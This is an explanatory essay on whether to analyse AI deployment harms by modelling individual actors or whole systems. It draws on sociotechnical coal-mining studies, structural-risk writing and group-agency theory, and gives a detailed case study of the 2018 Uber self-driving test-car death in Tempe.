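# Modelling systems and modelling actors in the analysis of AI deployment

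## What it means to model actors or to model a system

An AI deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence system in a real setting, for example to drive a car on public roads, set a retailer's prices or answer a bank's customers through a chatbot. When a deployment causes harm, or looks likely to, investigators and regulators want to know why, and analysts can explain it in two broad ways. An actor-level analysis explains the outcome by the aims, knowledge and choices of identified actors, while a system-level analysis explains it by structure, feedback and interaction, regardless of who fills the roles.

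An actor is a person, organisation, state or AI agent that an analyst treats as having aims and making choices. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, and an analyst may treat it as an actor or as a piece of equipment, depending on which gives the better account. Structure means the rules, incentives, relations and resources that shape what actors can do and what it costs them. ("System-level" in this sense has nothing to do with testing an "AI system" before release, an unlucky overlap of vocabulary.)

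Suppose a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong advice about loans. At the actor level, the analyst asks who approved the chatbot, what they knew of its errors and what else they could have done. Her evidence is specific to the case and includes emails, minutes, test results and testimony. The remedies are to fine, dismiss or better train whoever made the decision, or to retrain the model if she treats the chatbot itself as the actor. At the system level, she asks why people in that job would tend to approve such a chatbot, and how their approvals combine across the industry. She needs information on pay schemes, contracts and reporting lines, and comparisons with other people in the same job or the same people under different rules, because one bank's emails can't answer these questions. Her remedies change the rules, for instance by making every bank liable for what its chatbot tells customers.

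### The coal face

In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf complain that policymakers and AI companies use the word "sociotechnical" more and more, often loosely or without defining it. The idea of a sociotechnical system came out of British coal mines, and it refers to a set of people, organisations, rules and technology that an analyst considers together because they jointly produce the outcome.

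Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, describes in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) how the newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising in 1949, but productivity was not rising in step and absence averaged 20 per cent. Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a fellowship at the Institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, working in groups that swapped jobs and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Miners had worked this way before mechanisation, but the "longwall" method had then split the work into single tasks, with one man on each and supervisors coordinating them. The Haighmoor men had revived the old organisation at a higher level of mechanisation, and they had few accidents, low absence and high productivity. Trist and Bamforth published the first mining study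 in 1951. Engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, but Trist concluded that output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, a later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, measured this by comparing two longwall faces at neighbouring pits. Both were in the same seam and had the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On each face, cuttermen undercut the coal, fillers shovelled it on to a conveyor and set the roof supports, and pullers then moved the conveyor forward for the next day's cut. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one task and its own pay note. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared a single pay note equally and rotated between tasks and shifts.

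The conventional groups made extra work for one another. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the pullers. Management paid extra for the resulting work, so nobody objected much. Ancillary work took 32 per cent of face time on the conventional face and less than 1 per cent on the composite face. Of the 32 points, only 7 had unavoidable causes, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. Absence was 20.0 per cent of shifts on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent on the composite face. Even with full allowance for its worse haulage, the conventional face produced 78 per cent of its estimated potential, compared with 95 per cent for the composite face.

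This pit illustrates several terms used in the analysis of AI deployment. By the end of the filling shift, the conventional face was behind schedule in 69 per cent of its cycles. That lag was an emergent property, a property of the whole that arises from interaction between the parts and that no part has alone. It was also part of a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and either amplifies or dampens the original change. Lagging faces drew men away from maintenance, the neglected haulage interrupted the faces more often, and the faces fell further behind. No group would have earned more by taking more care on its own, so the arrangement was close to an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. A control structure is a diagram of who constrains whom in a system and what information comes back. Here it would run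 from the undermanager down through two ranks of supervisors to the face. Its weak point would be the information returning to management, which had come to accept the output as normal and did not see how much time the face was losing.

The undermanager had his own actor-level explanation, which blamed his troubles on the task groups' power to bid up prices. He had some grounds for this, since settling pay involved 170 separate items on the conventional face and only seven on the composite face. But the men on the conventional face could haggle over so many items because the pay scheme had divided the work into so many pieces.

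This evidence comes from one pair of faces, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size; they expected the better conventional faces to outproduce the weaker composite ones. There is also an actor-level explanation, since the composite team had picked its own members and may simply have been a better crew. A second comparison partly addresses this by setting the composite face beside an adjacent one, whose team was also composite and self-selected but kept more to fixed tasks and workplaces. The team that rotated more freely extracted 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal and had an absence rate of 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the other team. But each team had also chosen its own way of working, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the men.

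### Changing one agent

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is the most widely used statement of the system-level view for AI. They observed that analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. Both categories focus the analyst on the last step before the harm and on a single agent at that step, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, whose better behaviour would have cut the risk considerably. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

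In almost any case, an analyst can test whether to model an actor or the system by holding the setting fixed, changing that actor's conduct, and estimating the risk again. If the risk falls sharply, the actor was the right thing to model. If somebody else would soon have done much the same thing, both the explanation and the remedy lie in the setting.

Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to bring the war about. Armies moved by rail on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide on mobilisation quickly and could not mobilise only partially. States acting largely in defence, and unsure of each other's intentions, could therefore end up in a general war. The railways worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. Structural claims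 like this one are generally hard to test, because testing them requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. If the railway thesis is wrong, the choices of the ministers and generals who mobilised explain more of the war's outbreak.

The answer also depends on which agent one changes. Replacing one careless cutterman in the conventional pit would change almost nothing. Replacing the manager who oversaw some twenty mines around the Haighmoor could have mattered more, because the technical scheme for the new seam was his idea. On the composite face, negotiations between management and union lasted a year and might have failed without support from higher up. Some actors can change the structure that the rest have to work in, and an analyst who runs the test only on the people nearest the harm will miss them and always conclude that the structure is responsible.

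Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI and structure influence each other. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state could no longer count on being able to strike back after an attack, and even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI at all. Structure influenced AI when Uber's engineers, under career and market pressure, switched off a test car's emergency braking.

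The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, guards against a common misreading. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective on risks and denies that it is a third bin beside accidents and misuse. It follows that nobody can sensibly ask what share of AI risk is structural, because an analyst can examine any risk that way. One can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed. (The post equates the avalanche idea with Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", roughly a process that reaches the same result whichever agents carry it out.)

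### The older argument about levels

Social scientists were debating whether to model actors or systems long before anyone applied the question to AI. The standard reference in international relations is *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (Singer, 1961), which compares the choice to one between studying the flowers and studying the garden. Scholars who study the whole international system can see patterns that no single country displays, such as how often coalitions form and how long they last. They also tend to exaggerate the system's influence on states, underrate the influence states have on it, and treat all states as interchangeable. Scholars who study particular states learn more about motives and details, but they are tempted to overstate the differences between states, and in particular to credit their own country with the virtues and its rivals with the vices.

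The two kinds of statement can describe the same events and still need different evidence. A system-level statement might be that a conflict between two great powers tends to divide the world into two blocs, which one can check by counting alliances. A state-level statement might be that a great power facing an equal presses its weaker neighbours to join it, which one can check in diplomatic records. One statement may follow from the other, but the analyst has to show that it does. A later article, *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"* (2007), distinguishes the unit, which is what one studies, from the level, which is how one studies it. A single AI company can therefore be the unit in an analysis of either kind.

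Methodological individualism is the doctrine that a proper explanation of any social outcome must ultimately rest on the actions and attitudes of individual people. The best-known diagram of such an explanation is by the sociologist James Coleman, and sociologists call it "Coleman's boat". As *Understanding the Coleman boat* (Ylikoski 2021) explains, the diagram has four points connected by three arrows. The first arrow runs down from a large-scale social fact to the goals, beliefs and opportunities of the agents it affects, the second runs from those to what the agents do, and the third runs back up to the large-scale outcome. Each arrow stands for a question: how the social fact affects the agents, how their behaviour changes, and how the changed behaviour produces the outcome.

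The conventional coal face fits the diagram well. The social fact is that each task is paid separately. This gives the filler an interest in tonnage but none in the pullers' convenience, so he sets his supports carelessly, and the careless work of many such men makes the whole cycle run late. The last step is most often missing from explanations. Coleman's standing example was Max Weber's thesis that Protestant doctrine encouraged capitalism. Weber described how the doctrine shaped believers' values and attitude to work but was, Coleman complained, "almost totally silent" on how the conduct of many individuals added up to a new economic order. The collective result is rarely a simple sum of what individuals do. Most of the fourteen groups could be doing their own job passably while the face as a whole fell behind.

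Scholars disagree about whether every system-level explanation has to go down to the actors and back up. Little (2012), in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*, reads the diagram as requiring this and rejects the requirement, because other sciences explain things at their own level without descending to the parts each time, and social science may do so too. Ylikoski thinks the diagram requires less than its critics suppose. Its agents need not be individual people, and he treats it as a tool for finding gaps in an explanation that people who reject individualism can also use. The practical difference is smaller than the philosophical one. A regulator with good evidence that strict liability reduces accidents can act on it without knowing what each manager is thinking. She will need to know the steps between the rule and its effect when conditions change and she has to judge whether the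 rule will still work.

In actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s, analysts do not choose between modelling actors and modelling a system. Callon's 1986 study of scallop fishing in St Brieuc Bay uses the same vocabulary for fishermen, marine biologists and scallops, describing them all as parties whose cooperation a conservation project had to win. On this view, a large actor such as a ministry is a network of people, documents and machines that holds together well enough for outsiders to deal with it as one thing, and analysts cannot start from a fixed line between actor and structure. The theory offers a fair reason not to draw that line too early, but it is less useful for deciding which rule to change or whom to fine.

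### An organisation as actor and as system

The line between actors and systems is hardest to draw for organisations. People readily say that a company wanted something or knew about a defect, but a company is also a group of people with rules for combining their decisions. Combining decisions can go wrong even in a small committee.

In a hypothetical case, a company has built an AI system to sort hospital patients by urgency. The company is the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies an AI model or system, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses it. Three people at the company must decide whether to release the system. All three agree that the company should do so if, and only if, its tests were adequate and the hospital can supervise it.

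| | Tests adequate? | Hospital can supervise? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's judgments are consistent, but the committee, voting by majority on each question, affirms both conditions for release and then refuses it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this "discursive dilemma" in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), and they showed that the problem is not unique to majority voting.

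The proof is short for a committee of three. Suppose the committee must accept either each proposition or its negation, but not both, gives each member's vote equal weight, and applies the same rule to all propositions and their negations. When two members accept a proposition, the third accepts its negation. The committee must therefore always accept whichever has two votes (majority rule) or always accept whichever has one (minority rule). Majority rule gives the bottom row of the table. Under minority rule, the committee rejects both conditions, which have two votes each, and approves release, which has one. Both results are inconsistent, and no other rule meets the requirements. List and Pettit's general theorem resembles Kenneth Arrow's better-known result on combining people's rankings of three or more options, though Arrow's theorem does not apply straightforwardly to judgments of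 this kind.

A real committee resolves the conflict by giving up one of the requirements. It can vote on the two conditions and let those results determine the release decision, in which case the hospital gets the system although two of the three members oppose releasing it. Or it can vote only on release, in which case the system is withheld although neither reason for withholding it has majority support. The members hold the same views in both cases, so what happens to the patients depends on the voting procedure.

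Some philosophers conclude that a group with the right procedures is an agent in its own right. *Collective Wisdom* argues that this depends on how the group is organised. An expert panel or a central bank's monetary policy committee may qualify, but a random crowd of pedestrians does not, because it has no means of forming a joint judgment. One objection is that describing a group as an agent hides the manoeuvring inside it. If the committee votes only on the conditions, Member 2, who thinks the tests were adequate but opposes release, can block it by voting that the tests were inadequate. An analyst who records only that "the committee found the tests inadequate" will misunderstand what happened. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test and concludes that the dilemma bears on how to design institutions but does not support the idea of group minds.

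The analysis of a deployment can proceed without settling that. Coleman, whom Ylikoski quotes, thought some investigations could usefully regard formal organisations as "purposive actors", while in others the coherence of their action was what needed explaining. Treating a company as one actor is usually enough to predict how it will respond to a fine, but finding out why it released a product that most of the people deciding had opposed requires examining how the decision was made inside the company.

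### Two neighbouring distinctions

People often confuse the choice between modelling actors and modelling a system with the difference between an AI model and a deployed product. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A product combines the model with an interface, instructions, permissions and users. Chen and Metcalf say that a technical analysis includes questions such as whether the code works and whether it runs reliably in the laboratory, and argue that a sociotechnical analysis must add questions about how the technology performs once people interact with it. Those questions are worth adding, but adding them does not by itself make an analysis system-level.

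In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Mitt Regan's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the official investigation blamed human error under stress. The ship's equipment had correctly shown the plane climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one. Later research found that the display gave the plane's altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to work that out in their heads or by hand during a battle. A systems engineer had proposed showing the rate, but the proposal never reached the final design. This finding extends the explanation from the crew to the whole product, but the explanation is still at the actor level, because somebody passed over a good proposal. A system-level explanation would have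 to show how the navy's way of buying and testing software would have led other design teams to pass it over too. A fault inside an AI model can likewise have a system-level cause, if every developer in a market has reason to skimp on the same part of training.

For the same reason, a deployment can be unsafe even if the AI system is well aligned, meaning that it closely pursues what its developers or users intend. The railways of 1914, for example, did what their operators wanted, but may still have contributed to the outbreak of war.

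The accident and misuse labels cause a different confusion, because they sort harms by whether somebody intended them. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that "accident" makes a harm sound unforeseeable when the developers faced an obvious risk and did not take it seriously enough. Several readers disagreed. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded the point about rhetoric, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some pair of words for whether the people who switched a system on had wanted the result, since newcomers often assume that any talk of catastrophe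 must be about villains.

Byrnes is right that intention matters, but it matters most for blame and is little help in deciding whether to explain a harm at the level of actors or of the system. A deliberate disinformation campaign may depend on a model that researchers published because their careers rewarded publication, and an unintended crash may be due to one engineer whom any competent colleague would have stopped. One commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* noted that lawyers already use a finer scale than accident and misuse, running from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to harm nobody could have expected. Every point on that scale describes an actor's state of mind. Determining whether a rival company in the same position would have done the same thing requires evidence about the rival.

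## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had added its own sensors and driving software. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

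The main source on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). This federal agency investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes without assigning fault. Its investigators had data from the car timed to fractions of a second, video of the operator, her phone records and ATG's policies, so they could examine both what Vasquez did and the arrangement she worked in.

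### The last six seconds

The car found objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. ATG's software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path from its class and its previously tracked positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary and did not account for pedestrians who meant to cross outside a crosswalk.

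| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between moving along the next lane and stationary |
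| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

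The car tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before its software predicted that she would be in the car's path. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would continue along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles there usually do, but it treated her as stationary again whenever the classification changed.

ATG defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then delayed braking for one second, which ATG called "action suppression", because ATG feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her to the hazard during the pause. After the pause, the software would brake up to its limits if that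 could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed nearly 27 metres to stop, braking at 7 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, braking at that rate immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept it above 30 mph. Removing the one-second pause alone would therefore have achieved fairly little. But a slower car would also have arrived later, and Herzberg was nearly across. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports a police calculation that she needed only enough time to walk another 2.1 feet.

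The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever ATG's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that, with these systems on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's upper limit for avoiding pedestrians was 43 mph, about the car's speed at the time. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

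These findings complicate Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, written before the final report came out, that engineers switched off the emergency braking under career and market pressure. Volvo's braking was off, but Volvo and ATG both told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. ATG's own software could brake in an emergency, within limits its engineers had set. The NTSB did not examine bonuses, careers or rival companies, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. The incompatibility was real, but ATG was able to fix it once it had a strong reason to, which gives their account some support. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, ATG had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system took priority, and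 resumed testing with both switched on.

### The operator

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the first lap of the test route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet on which operators recorded events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

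The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

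Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, so the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, took the case. In March 2019 she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

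If an analyst changes only Vasquez's conduct, Herzberg probably survives, which is a good reason to treat Vasquez as an actor whose choices mattered. It is less clear how much that change would reduce the risk of such a death across the whole test programme. ATG employed 254 operators in Tempe, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Managers usually looked at the cabin video only after someone had reported a problem, so more operators had probably broken the policy. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Another operator might well have been watching the road that night, but the programme depended on every operator watching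 the road on every trip.

### The arrangement around her

People tend to stop monitoring a machine properly when it seldom fails, which psychologists call "automation complacency". They get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so improving a test car can make its operator less reliable. The NTSB cites evidence of this from air traffic control, simulated industrial plants, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. In its view, ATG should therefore have expected and planned for operators' inattention.

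The NTSB also called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency, which the evidence doesn't fully support. Complacency typically makes attention drift, but Vasquez had been streaming the show since 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and the NTSB itself describes her longest glance as deliberate. Complacency may explain why she felt safe streaming the show, but the streaming was not an involuntary lapse.

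When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. In September and October of that year, ATG simplified recording by installing a tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. The operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her who might spot a hazard or object if she used a phone. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that the managers had become complacent too, deciding they could do without the second person because testing was going well.

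ATG had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Managers could have used the cabin cameras to see who was using a phone, but nobody checked the footage regularly. Macrae, who draws on company reviews and press reports as well as the official investigation, adds that new software could go on to public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests. Operators could not halt testing when they had a safety concern, and some reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible.

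Macrae coded 48 public documents and sorted the sources of risk into five groups. Structural risks come from how parts of the system depend on one another, and organisational risks from how people manage and supervise it. Technological risks come from the equipment's capabilities and limits, epistemic risks from gaps in what people know about it, and cultural risks from shared values and habits. Structural risks are the most useful group here because they concern how failures spread. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her tracking history, so it could not predict her path. By the time it registered an emergency, its braking rules prevented a strong response. Macrae calls this a "failure cascade". Macrae derived the five groups from this one crash and presents them as provisional.

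Much of this evidence is about one company, so it could equally support an actor-level account with ATG as the actor. The reason to look beyond ATG is the rules that applied to every developer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. When the NTSB reported, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona did not require an application from companies that kept a person in the car.

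*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) reports that Uber had planned to test in California but disputed the need for a permit. California revoked its vehicle registrations, and Arizona's governor encouraged it to test there instead. A strict rule in one state can therefore move a risk to a state with a looser rule, and an analyst who studied either state alone would miss this. By the time of the crash, however, San Francisco was one of Uber ATG's five test locations.

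It is harder to show that better oversight would have saved Herzberg. In July 2018, partly in response to her death, Pennsylvania issued guidance asking developers testing on roads with speed limits above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing there applied, and Pennsylvania asked each for more information before approving its application. That suggests developers will cooperate with a review, but the NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether reviews reduce crashes. California requires developers to report how often their software disengages, and the NTSB noted a criticism that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

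### Rasmussen's levels and the AcciMap

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, offers a way to set out contributions from people as far apart as a governor and a test driver. It divides a hazardous activity into levels. Governments make laws, regulators and industry associations turn them into detailed rules, companies turn the rules into policy, managers turn policy into plans, and staff act on the plans. The work itself, with its equipment and surroundings, is at the bottom. Information about how the work is going should travel up so that people at each level can correct their decisions.

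Rasmussen thought that accidents usually grow out of normal behaviour. People at every level try to save money and effort, and each small saving may look reasonable to the person making it. Together, these savings can gradually move an operation towards the limit of what is safe, until an ordinary variation, such as a pedestrian crossing in an unexpected place, causes an accident. ATG's change from two operators to one fits this pattern, because the tablet had made the second operator's job easier.

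An analyst using this framework first draws an Actor Map, which places everyone who could have influenced the outcome on the appropriate level. She then makes an AcciMap by writing what each of them did, or failed to do, that contributed to the accident in a box on that actor's level, and drawing arrows from each box to whatever it helped cause. The table below is a short AcciMap of the Tempe crash, based on the NTSB's findings. The first two columns make up the Actor Map, and the letters in the last column replace the arrows.

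| Level | Actor or equipment | Contribution | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Arizona's governor | A. Allows testing with a person on board without an application | C |
| Regulators | NHTSA | B. Leaves safety self-assessments voluntary and unevaluated | C |
| Company and local government | ATG | C. Tests without a formal safety plan or a dedicated safety manager | E, F, G, H |
| | City of Tempe | D. Has a brick pattern on the central reservation that looks like a path | J |
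| Management and engineering | ATG's managers | E. Cut the crew from two to one | I |
| | ATG's supervisors | F. Rarely review cabin video | I |
| | ATG's engineers | G. Delay and limit the software's emergency braking | L |
| | ATG and Volvo | H. Arrange for Volvo's braking to switch off during testing | L |
| Staff and road users | Vasquez | I. Looks at her phone | L |
| | Herzberg | J. Crosses away from a crosswalk | K, L |
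| Work and equipment | Driving software | K. Fails to predict her path | L |
| | Test car | L. Hits her at 39 mph | |

The evidence for the arrows varies greatly, although they all look the same. The link from G to L is based on recorded data and known braking rules, and the link from I to L on measured sight lines and braking tests. The link from A to C is a guess about how ATG would have behaved if Arizona had asked for a safety plan. The link from D to J is weaker still, because investigators could not establish how Herzberg reached the central reservation. An analyst who wants to choose between remedies has to judge the strength of each link herself.

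### Eight methods applied to one crash

The most systematic comparison of methods for analysing this crash came from a British project. Britain has permanent bodies to investigate air, rail and sea accidents but had none for roads, where about 1,700 people were dying each year. The RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, asked Neville Stanton, a human factors specialist, which method a road investigation body should use. Stanton's report, *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, and an academic paper of the same title by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash.

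Three of the methods mainly trace events. Fault Tree Analysis works backwards from the accident through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Bow-Tie puts causes and safeguards on one side of the hazard and consequences on the other. STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) gives each participant a row on a timeline. A fourth method, HFACS (the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme), sorts failures into fixed categories, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences.

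The other four methods, including AcciMap, focus more on interaction. Analysts use FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to look for normal variations in performance that combine badly. Stanton mapped 13 functions for this crash with it, 7 of which had gone wrong. EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork – Broken Links) maps tasks, people and information as networks, and an analysis using a variant for past events showed failures in 9 of 16 tasks. STAMP-CAST is based on Nancy Leveson's safety theory and is used to look for failures of control between levels.

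Stanton and colleagues scored the methods on four sets of criteria. The first was how many of six levels, from equipment to government, each method covers. The second was how many of seven principles of accident causation, all drawn from Rasmussen, it can represent. These include the principles that accidents have several interacting causes, that communication between levels fails, and that operations drift from safe to unsafe. The other two sets were scientific quality, such as reliability and validity, and practicality, such as training needs and ease of use. The table gives a selection of the scores.

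| Method | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) | Evidence of reliability and validity | Ease of use | Time to apply | Evidence of practical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Bow-Tie | 3 | 4 | n/a | Medium | Medium | High |
| EAST-BL | 5 | 5 | n/a | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fault Tree Analysis | 4 | 5 | High | Medium | Medium | High |
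| FRAM | 4 | 3 | n/a | Low | High | Medium |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| STAMP-CAST | 6 | 5 | n/a | Low | High | Medium |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | n/a | High | Medium | Medium |

They recommended AcciMap, together with the Actor Map that precedes it. AcciMap tied for first with STAMP-CAST on levels and with Fault Tree Analysis on scientific quality, and it ranked first outright on the principles and on practicality. The one principle it missed was gradual drift, because a single diagram does not show change over time. Their AcciMap of the crash used eight levels, adding national committees and international influences, and linked 39 decisions, actions and events. The Actor Map identified 19 actors. They argued that with a shared list of categories, an investigation body could combine the maps of many crashes and see which actors and failures recur.

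Stanton names three raters, including himself, each with at least 17 years in the field. People with that experience can judge which levels a method prompts an analyst to examine and how hard it is to learn. They probably did not favour their own inventions, since Stanton co-created EAST-BL and it did not win. However, the criteria favoured AcciMap, because Rasmussen devised both the method and the principles, and Stanton concedes that its high score on those principles is "no surprise". Giving a method credit for covering government also assumes that government belongs in the explanation, but an investigation has to find out whether it does.

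Expert scores cannot show that a method gives the right answer. To test reliability, several teams would have to map the same crash independently and compare the results. Validity is harder to test because the teams would need another way to know the true causes. Stanton and colleagues call reliability and validity arguably the most important scientific criteria, and found little evidence on either for most methods. They also let the analyst choose the actors, so two teams could start with different lists.

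Stanton and colleagues' own maps show how much the analysis depends on the facts used. They worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news stories, and described the road as unlit and Volvo's braking as disabled to avoid an erratic ride. The NTSB later found that streetlights lit the road well enough for an operator to see Herzberg, and it recorded the technical reasons for switching off the braking. By then, Stanton and colleagues had included better lighting among their 21 potential recommendations. A method can prompt an investigator to ask about lighting, but the investigator still has to inspect the road to find the answer.

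Stanton and colleagues say that all the contributing factors need attention to keep an accident from recurring. But Stanton's fault tree for the crash joins its three main branches with "AND": Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, the emergency braking failed to activate, and Vasquez reacted too late. On that logic, removing any one branch would have prevented this collision. Working at several levels still makes sense for future crashes, because nobody knows in advance which safeguard will fail. But some remedies may be more valuable than others, and an AcciMap with 39 boxes does little to help a regulator rank them.

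### Blame and the nearest human

A common objection to system-level accounts is that they make it hard to blame anyone. If 19 actors contributed to a death, each can blame the other 18. Vasquez knew that ATG prohibited phones, and ATG had dismissed colleagues of hers for using them. An account that treats her conduct as the predictable result of a bad system seems to excuse a choice she was free not to make.

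The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has described the opposite error. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish's 2019 article calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, attention focused on operators who had been trying to make sense of confusing information from their equipment.

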